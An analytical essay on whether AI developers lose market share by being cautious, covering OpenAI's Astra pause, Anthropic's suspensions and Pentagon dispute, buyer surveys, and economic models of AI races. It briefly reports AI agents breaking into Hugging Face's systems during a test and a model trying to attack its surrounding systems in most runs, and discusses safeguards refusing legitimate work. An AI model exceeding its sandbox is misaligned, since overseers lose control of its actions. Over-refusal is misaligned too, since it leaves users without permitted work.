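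OpenAI was lucky in its timing. Fable 5 was still off the market when the GPT-5.6 preview began, and had only eight days on general sale before GPT-5.6 was generally released too. Since the government was holding back both leading American developers at once, neither could take much market share from the other. Chinese developers and Google were free to gain share, but Google's was falling.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

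The pause on Astra comes closest to the situation that worries critics of caution, in which one developer stops by choice while its main rival carries on. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking skills, meaning roughly that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that point (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). A week later Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

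News reports tended to merge several delays into one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but some of its training stopped too. OpenAI paused its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed Astra's release, which was the only delay that directly affected customers. OpenAI had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't say how many weeks of sales it gave up. The company released the model soon afterwards as GPT-6 Astra.

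Few customers, if any, left OpenAI over the pause. Between July and October, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% to 40.6%, while Anthropic's rose from 43.5% to 44.8%. Anthropic gained slightly more, but it had been gaining more for over a year. The October figure also includes the period after Astra's release, so a dip in August and a rebound might not show up. Customers still had a good OpenAI model during the pause, because GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale only a month before it began.

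The costs inside the company look larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A fixed computing budget therefore supports about 17% less of that work than before. Unlike the pause, this expense continues after the model ships, and a rival can avoid it by monitoring less.

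Keeping staff may have offset some of what OpenAI lost by pausing. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI may also have ended up with a better product. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the extra weeks, since OpenAI credits several long-running projects.

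### Delays that companies choose and delays that governments order

Anthropic held Mythos back at a convenient time, when no one else had an equal model and Anthropic's computing power was stretched. OpenAI had less freedom over Astra because crossing a written threshold triggered the pause. But OpenAI itself judged whether the model had crossed that threshold, and it was rewriting the policy at the time.

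Government-ordered delays aren't random either. They target the newest and most capable models, so they tend to hit a company when it is strong. But the June order, unlike any chosen delay before it, took away a product that Anthropic's customers had started to use. Customers who waited for Mythos had no reason to fear suddenly losing access to Claude. After 12 June they did, and some advisers told companies to keep a second model ready and to include export controls in their purchasing reviews. An analyst told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that foreign customers might drift towards domestic suppliers, though he thought Europe had no real alternative.

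FutureSearch tried to estimate this kind of damage. Its central forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order, but its pessimistic estimate of the company's value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The chance it gave of a share sale by late May 2027 also fell, from about 88% to 78%. Most of these declines reversed when the government lifted the order, and Anthropic went public in November. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that the order barely affected customers' spending, while investors learned that the government could switch off the company's best product.

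### How much a few weeks can reveal

Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that two measurements of Anthropic's run rate, taken about two and a half months apart, can't isolate the effect of such a short suspension, and that three days of access can't make customers dependent on a model. Both points seem right, and they weaken the reassuring interpretation as much as the alarming one. Customers who have barely begun to use a model lose little when it is withdrawn, so their behavior doesn't show what would happen if a developer withdrew one they had relied on for a year.

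Annual contracts also make losses harder to see, since only about 5% of them would have come up for renewal during the 18 days. If a large customer decided in June to leave Anthropic, the loss might not appear in anyone's figures until 2027. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes this to weaker models, which is a more convincing explanation than a delayed reaction to the suspension, but quarterly totals would look much the same either way.

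Any effect on market share is probably small. Based on Tellis and colleagues' estimates for older software markets, trailing by one quality point for 18 days would reduce a brand's market share by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even if AI customers react ten times as fast, the loss would be about 0.7 points. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses changed by more than that in both June and July.

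## Whether buyers reward care and punish accidents

If enough customers prefer to buy from a careful developer, it may lose few of them by releasing late or narrowly, and the argument that caution cedes the market fails at its second step. People tell researchers that they want safe AI, but it is much less clear that they choose it or pay for it.

### What people say and what they choose

In late 2023, 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities of an AI's responses mattered to them, then scored more than 29,000 responses from 21 models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the ratings with the scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average, below helpfulness (89.6) and accuracy (88.7) but above creativity (69.8). Yet among responses to the same question, those with more warnings and caveats scored no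 better, and those with more refusals, or more reminders that they came from an AI, scored about two points lower for each additional standard deviation of such language.

The participants may have been sincere. They didn't see responses with more caveats as safer. They also rated their preferred responses 85 for safety on average, higher than for any other quality, so many may have felt that every model offered was safe enough. People who gave a quality high priority tended to prefer models that other participants had rated highly for it. A developer may therefore gain something from seeming safe, but probably not from visible caution.

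Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems for medical care, bank loans or teaching. Each system had four ethical features from a list of 11. Avoiding harm came fifth, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust, and its effect was small. The estimates imply that people would choose a system that avoided harm over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity, the least valued feature, about 54% of the time, or 57% in medical care.

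Participants differed widely around those averages. For 8% of them, avoiding harm mattered so much that they would pick the safer system about 89% of the time. The largest group, 47%, hardly cared about any feature except whether somebody was responsible for the system. A developer could perhaps build a business on the 8%, but the experiment left out price, so it doesn't show how much they would pay.

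*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) did include price, using a June 2026 survey that offered 1,999 American users pairs of hypothetical subscription plans. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training data at $2.97. All three features benefit the user, and the first may even work against safety, because developers use human reviewers to check suspected misuse.

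More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. If most people don't know this about their own account, few can know how thoroughly a developer has tested a model for dangerous abilities.

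Other surveys suggest more willingness to pay, but for data protection. Usercentrics' *The State of Digital Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 52% of consumers would pay extra for a brand that was open about how it used their data in AI. The average premium was 7%, or $1.40 a month on a $20 monthly subscription. Laleva's *New Research From Usercentrics* (2026) reports that the survey covered 11,000 people in seven markets, but Usercentrics sells privacy software and has a commercial interest in the result.

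*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. Those who used the service were willing to pay more than theory predicted, perhaps because the guarantee was absolute, unlike any guarantee a developer could give that its model is safe.

There is less evidence on what firms would pay. Companies in Menlo Ventures' survey cited "security and safety" as a reason for choosing a new model, but the survey didn't separate protecting their own data from protecting other people.

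Trust alone doesn't bring market share, either. Among the people in Zou's survey who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant and 58% had ChatGPT. Of those who used Claude, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations. If use builds trust, a reputation for care won't do much to attract people who have never tried the product.

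### The Pentagon refusal and Claude's downloads

In early 2026, consumers had an unusually simple way to reward a company for restraint. On Friday 27 February, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store the next day, and some social media users urged people to drop ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Over the following week, by Anthropic's own count, more than a million people signed up each day, and Claude became the top AI app in more than 20 countries, Fortune (2026) reported.

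ChatGPT was back in first place by about the second week of March, according to 9to5Mac. Claude kept many of its new users after that. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the following monthly estimates of each main chatbot app's share of daily users in the US.

| Share of daily users | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | not given | 38.7% | 38.1% |

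Claude's share grew by a factor of about 2.5 from January to February, before the refusal could have had much effect, and by about the same factor from February to March. Apptopia credits the rise largely to a better product and advertising for the app. The proportion of users who abandoned Claude had already fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. Claude had entered Apple's top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

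Even the size of the first jump is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Sensor Tower estimates that put Claude ahead of ChatGPT in US downloads that week. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT was still ahead on the first two days.

Most of Claude's new users seem to have kept using ChatGPT. Apptopia found that 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June despite the calls for a boycott, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

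The newcomers may have stayed, however. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reported in September that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. Anyone counted in that figure must have signed up by about March.

The refusal may have paid for itself. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. AppMagic, another analytics firm, estimates that people spent $97.2 million in Claude's mobile app in July, up from $7.5 million in January, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). That increase comes to almost $1.1 billion a year, so the refusal needed to cause only about a tenth of it to replace the contract's revenue.

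Besides the contract, Anthropic lost partnerships with defense contractors. A court battle over the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk continued into the autumn. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection.

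The Pentagon went to less restrictive suppliers. According to the BBC, it expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI and had stopped using Claude by early October, about two months later than planned because Claude was built into several of its systems. So Anthropic did lose that customer, though the switch took eight months.

Consumers who rewarded Anthropic gave up nothing, since Claude answered their questions just as well as before. They may appreciate safeguards less when those safeguards interrupt their own work.

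### Safeguards that block legitimate work

In early September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos and said their safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. For some users, cybersecurity interventions would fall by roughly 60% per session. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the changes followed customers' complaints about how often the models refused. Anthropic also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data, after at first requiring storage.

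An 85% cut in the number of questions stopped need not mean a large loss of protection. Suppose that 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99 of them while wrongly stopping 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 10,100 questions, about 10,000 of them harmless. A better filter could stop 85% fewer questions and still catch all 99 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold for stepping in would be a cruder way to get the same reduction, and would let some dangerous questions through. Outsiders can't tell from the percentage how much of Anthropic's reduction came from each method.

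Customers' complaints seem to have had an effect within three months of Fable's release. Such pressure is useful when a filter is clumsy, because a more accurate one is better for everybody. Once the easy improvements run out, the same pressure favors letting more risky requests through, and the people those requests might harm don't have the customers' channels for complaining.

Developers don't always give customers what they want. In the same week, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but released the model anyway. OpenAI's share of Ramp's business customers was slightly higher in October than in July, so the safeguards don't appear to have driven many customers away.

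### Cruise, Character.AI and Grok

Careless launches can appear to do companies little financial harm at first. Bing kept its users after its chatbot's strange conversations, and Google's shares recovered from Bard's mistake. Worse accidents have cost companies much more, mostly through regulators and courts rather than through buyers.

The robotaxi business offers the closest comparison between a faster company and a more careful one. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, to sell driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

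California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted its service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

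Fines over the crash came to only about $2 million, so losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, and it might have given up eventually even without the crash. Cruise's cars were off the road before customers had much chance to punish the company.

Waymo took over much of the market that Cruise left. By February 2026 it was selling more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Waymo has had accidents too. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company contacted federal regulators the same day and kept its permits. Careful testing probably helped Waymo, but its candor with regulators may have mattered as much. Google's money also mattered, because it let Waymo wait.

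Character.AI lost its business more slowly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families also sued. A year after the first lawsuit the service still had about 20 million monthly users, so the publicity had not driven most users away. The company then barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several cases.

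The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Google had hired away the company's founders two years earlier.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, harmed people who had never used it. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used it to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing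 clothes.

Investors and users were less troubled. Musk's company announced $20 billion of new funding on 6 January, during the scandal. In Zou's survey five months later, 20% of American AI users had used Grok in the past month, though it was the main assistant of fewer than 2%. Without a figure from before the scandal, we can't tell whether use had fallen.

### Who pays for safety when companies build on a model

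Businesses have a stronger reason than consumers to buy safe AI, because they bear the cost when a chatbot misleads or insults their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to a model to several competing companies. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each company over its fee. The companies can add their own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the companies money through fines or lost reputation, and more training data makes accidents rarer.

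Tsoy finds that the companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. If there are five companies, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the formulas imply that the companies use about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. That is still about 3% less than would be best for the companies and their customers together.

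More competition doesn't necessarily make products safer. Each company sells less, so it gains less from cutting the cost of each sale, and the combined safety spending of a company and its provider can fall.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its work helps every company, while it recovers only the share of the benefit that it can bargain for. Suppose it gets half the gains from each deal through a flat subscription, and has to quadruple its safety data to double their usefulness. If the companies also do safety training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. The companies make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe but the safety costs more. If the companies do no safety training, their customers' safety depends on what the provider chose to do.

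Regulators can't fix this just by moving existing liability from the companies to the provider, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. New liability can raise safety spending, though it also makes AI less profitable. Safety is generally lower when companies build on an open-weight model, because they don't benefit from a provider's continuing work.

If Tsoy is right, a careful developer that sells to businesses should recover some of its safety spending through higher fees, and it is less threatened by a careless rival than a developer that sells to consumers is. But the model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice and offensive replies, and leaves out catastrophes. It also counts accidents only to the extent that they cost the companies money.

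### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

A customer who suffers from a faulty product can stop buying it, which gives competitors a reason to offer something better. This pressure is missing when a product harms someone who didn't buy it. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered with Grok can't respond by canceling a subscription, and the pedestrian in San Francisco couldn't have avoided Cruise by choosing Waymo.

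Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents $5 million of harm to its customers and $20 million of harm to other people. It is worth having, but customers who understand it perfectly will pay at most $5 million extra, so a developer that cares only about profit won't build it. A less careful rival can leave it out and charge less. The developer would recover the full cost only if fines, lawsuits or bad publicity made it bear at least a quarter of the harm to outsiders.

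Customers can also undervalue their own safety. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw, and many of Character.AI's users were too young to judge the risk. Still, these users or their families could notice the harm and knew which company to blame. When a hacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital, the patients may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

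Courts can make up for some of this, but only up to what a company can pay. If a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, while its owners expect to lose only $10 million. Insurers could close part of the gap by charging riskier developers more. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

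## Models of racing between developers

Developers who believe that caution cedes the market may hurry even if they are wrong. Economists and other researchers have built models of AI races that show how much the fear of losing could make developers rush, and under what conditions rivals might slow down together.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Enmity, e, measures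 how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that makes a small cut to its safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win gains it s·e. With n teams, though, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(e·n), or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and µ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, that rises to 80%. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams take every precaution and no disaster happens.

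The two-team cases differ only in how bad the teams think it is to come second. An executive who thinks losing a launch means losing the market has an e close to 1, while one who expects to catch up with the next model has a much lower e. The risk is just as high if the first executive is mistaken.

This race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, e at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader also cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

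Armstrong and colleagues model a race to one decisive invention. In today's AI market, a developer that loses one launch can try again within months, which should lower e, the model's measure of how much a team minds a rival winning. Teams in the model also choose a safety level only once, so they can't react to what a rival does.

### The reward for releasing first

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers who start work at the same time. After time t, each developer's model has quality 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly and then levels off towards 1. The harm a model does is the square of the difference between its quality and 1. Whoever releases first permanently takes a share α of the market, and the other gets the rest. Each developer discounts the future at a rate of 0.1, so profit is worth about 10% less if it comes one unit of time later.

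A lone developer releases at t = 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the wait. A developer whose rival has already released has no reason to hurry, so it also waits until 2.40. But before either has released, each wants to go just ahead of the other as long as leading has a higher payoff than following. This competition, called preemption, makes the first release earlier, until leading and following have equal payoffs.

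Qi's formulas give these results for different values of α. The follower releases at 2.40 in every row.

| Share of the first to release (α) | When the leader releases | Quality of its model | Profit of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

When α is 60%, one developer leads and the other follows, rather than both releasing at the earlier date as Qi writes. If both released at 0.72 and split the market, each would earn 0.24, but either could earn 0.29 by waiting until 2.40. This also weakens one piece of Qi's evidence, the release of four leading models within days of each other in November 2025, because a developer that had just lost the race to be first should have waited.

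Even a small reward for being first makes developers release much sooner. If the leader gets 51% of the market instead of half, it releases about 30% sooner, because a developer close to its best release date loses very little by going slightly early. A careful developer that settles for second place has a smaller market share than its faster rival but earns the same profit, because its model is much better. Both earn less than they would if neither hurried.

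If release order makes no difference but one developer believes that the first to release will get 60%, that developer releases at 0.72 and earns 0.24, when it could have earned 0.36 by waiting until 2.40. Its model also does about 29 times as much harm as the later one would have. Its rival, which waits, loses nothing. A real developer might learn from this and wait longer next time, but Qi's developers release only once.

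The weakest assumption is that α doesn't depend on quality. In the last row, a model with a quality of 0.08 keeps 90% of the market against one with a quality of 0.91. In the software markets that Tellis and colleagues studied, better products usually overtook larger ones, and OpenAI lost half its share of business customers in less than two years. A realistic α for business customers is probably not far above one half, though the 51% row shows that even this may cause some haste.

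More rivals make the race worse. If the first of three developers to release takes 60% of the market and the other two split the rest, the leader releases at 0.28 instead of 0.72, because a developer that follows now gets only 20%.

### Standards and waiting periods

Regulators could end this race by banning releases below a minimum quality. If they count harm and customers' benefits equally, the best release date for society is 2.64, when quality reaches 0.93, so that should be the minimum. This date is only slightly later than a developer with no rival would choose, so nearly all the haste in this example comes from the race rather than from indifference to harm. But Qi assumes that whatever makes a model better also makes it safer. If safety work competed with product work for the same staff, a developer without rivals might neglect it too.

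A tax equal to the harm has a smaller effect because it charges the leader for the harm but doesn't remove the reward for releasing first. With α at 70%, it moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78.

A quality standard is useful only if regulators can define and measure quality. Qi points out that Europe's work on technical standards for AI has run late several times, and that a standard nobody can state precisely may do no more than delay releases. Developers may also release earlier in countries that have no standard.

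Qi argues that simple delays backfire. Suppose α is 60% and regulators make every developer wait 0.3 units of time between declaring a model finished and releasing it. According to Qi, the leader will still aim to release at 0.72, so it will declare its model finished at 0.42. Regulators don't allow changes to the model during the review, so customers get a model with a quality of 0.34 instead of 0.51.

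Qi accepts that a delay need not backfire if developers can keep improving a model during the review. But freezing the model during the review also removes the reason to declare early. A developer that declares at 0.42 permanently gives up quality, just as it would if it released at 0.42 with no rule in place. The wait cuts the leader's and the follower's profits by the same 3%, so leading and following are still equally profitable at 0.72. The leader therefore declares at 0.72 and releases at 1.02, with a quality of 0.51. This result follows from the algebra in Qi's own appendix, although the paper then concludes that the delay backfires.

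If developers can keep working during the wait, the leader declares at 0.42 and releases at 0.72, again with a quality of 0.51. Only a wait longer than 0.72 would then improve the AI. So in Qi's model a short mandatory delay doesn't change the AI's quality. Real reviews could do more, because reviewers may find faults that the developer missed.

### Previews as part of the race

Qi also considers staged release. A developer that opens its model to a tenth of the market gets a tenth of the share it would have had, and learns something about the model's dangers before opening it to everyone. This preview is more useful when the harm is more uncertain. Developers will keep it shorter when the reward for going first is larger, because each week of narrow access gives up more. Those who overestimate the reward will therefore end their previews too early, which makes harm more likely.

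A preview can also be in a developer's own interest. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer deciding when to give a new model to people who defend computer systems and when to give it to everyone, including attackers. If both sides get it at once, attackers gain more speed from it, because they only have to turn a known flaw into a weapon, while defenders have to build and test a patch. Giving defenders the model early was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases.

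The result fits what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it is weak evidence about competition. The inputs are estimates from language models, and the game has only one developer, so no rival can take the market during the head start.

### A risk that every developer shares

In Qi's model, the harm falls on the public. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers won't slow down for their own sake even if a disaster would ruin them too. Suppose that going first is worth 60, going second is worth 40, and there is a 30% chance of a disaster that wipes out both. The two values fall to 42 and 28, so going first is still worth one and a half times as much. However large the risk is, it lowers both values by the same proportion. This holds only if the risk is the same whoever goes first and whenever they go. If one developer's restraint makes a disaster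 less likely, the risk does affect the comparison.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of building human-level AI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

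When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody built the technology. For example, suppose four equal firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys each firm's existing business, worth 30. A firm that races expects to gain 12.5 and lose 15. A firm that drops out still expects to lose 15 if the others carry on and the risk stays the same, so it races despite an expected net loss of 2.5.

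This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why a company might sincerely ask for rules that bind the whole industry. It also affects what governments should do about computing power. In this model, extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then put resources into both speed and safety.

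### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a race might speed up AI development. In the model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

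| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise their joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

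Gan explains the gap by how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative risk before a developer accepts it. Under a rule that applies to every developer, a reduction of only 0.25% is enough to make up for getting the profits later. A racing developer requires 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again make up for the later profits, 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

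These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the commercial contest to the level that would make them do so. The model therefore can't show that developers are racing at this pace or that commercial fear is this strong. It does show that if developers are racing at this pace, what they lose by waiting and their neglect of shared danger are together much too small to explain it.

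The results also depend on the size of the assumed danger. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%. But if each developer still counts only a third of the danger it adds, removing the reward for speed closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, instead of 91%. If developers already counted all of the danger they add, removing the reward would account for only 20% of the gap, instead of 39%.

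Slowing down improves safety only if safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, a delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calculation even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

More safety work alone doesn't slow the race. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power used for safety rose from 5% to 25% for every developer, they responded by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, to have little effect on speed. But the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Developers that need this revenue have to use much of their computing power to serve customers, and they can lose those customers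 long before anyone wins a final prize.

### When slowing down together can last

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than capability does at full speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced developer's capability exceeds safety knowledge. While it does, a disaster may happen at any time and end both developers' profits. Each developer's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

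Suppose capability can grow by one unit a year and safety knowledge by half a unit. Each unit of capability adds 20% to a developer's own profits and takes 10% from its rival's. If both race, each gains a net 10% per unit, so the extra half unit a year adds 5% a year to profits. When the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, both developers are better off racing than pacing, even if they trust each other completely, so no agreement to pace will hold.

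A leader that slows down alone gives up the full 20% on each unit, or 10% a year. When the risk is above 10% a year, the leader would rather slow down even if its rival keeps going, so the race can't last. When the risk is between 5% and 10%, pacing and racing are both stable because each developer does what it expects the other to do, even though both would earn more by pacing.

The belief that caution cedes the market could do the most harm in this middle range. Here neither the technology nor the customers force the two developers to race, and they might stop if each changed what it expected of the other. Outside the range, their beliefs about each other matter much less. Faster safety research lowers both limits of the range. If safety knowledge grew by 0.8 units a year, they would fall to 2% and 4%, so a smaller danger would be enough to make pacing worthwhile.

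Developers can also support pacing with a threat to race if the other side does. That works only if they would notice in time.

### Models that stay inside the company

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that neither developer can see what the other has built until it is deployed. A developer that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. The longer a model stays hidden, the larger the lead, so pacing may break down.

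The effect of hiding models depends on how close the risk is to the lower limit. In the example above, with profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing can last at a risk of 6% a year if models stay hidden for less than about two years. At 5.1%, pacing fails if they stay hidden for more than about ten weeks. When the risk is above the upper limit, pacing can last however long models stay hidden.

This matters for staged release because a developer that delays its public launch for safety may also prolong the time its rivals can't see what it has. A rival that suspects a hidden lead has more reason to hurry, even if safety was the real reason for the delay. The problem is probably worse than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. They assume that a hidden AI model brings neither profit nor danger until its release, but developers already use unreleased models to write code, and OpenAI's agents broke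 into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Developers can delay releasing a model without keeping its capabilities secret. In April 2026, Anthropic described what Mythos could do, nine weeks before it sold a comparable model to the public. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow a company's internal progress. Rivals would then learn about a new capability soon after it emerged, and the developer could still take its time releasing the model.

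### How rivals respond to restraint

Much of the argument over caution is about how competitors respond when one developer chooses to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too if the first developer's commitment is credible. A catastrophe would hurt every firm, and a firm under less pressure from its rivals can spend more on preventing one.

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals also slow down, but not to the same pace. If one of three developers adopts the pace a common rule would set and the other two choose freely, those two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three.

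If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may not do the same. Gan finds that they slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each developer would keep without it, and otherwise speed up. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each would keep, and with four, more than eight times. When one developer drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, but each extra month of speed can also become more valuable, especially in a crowded race where each developer's chances were already low.

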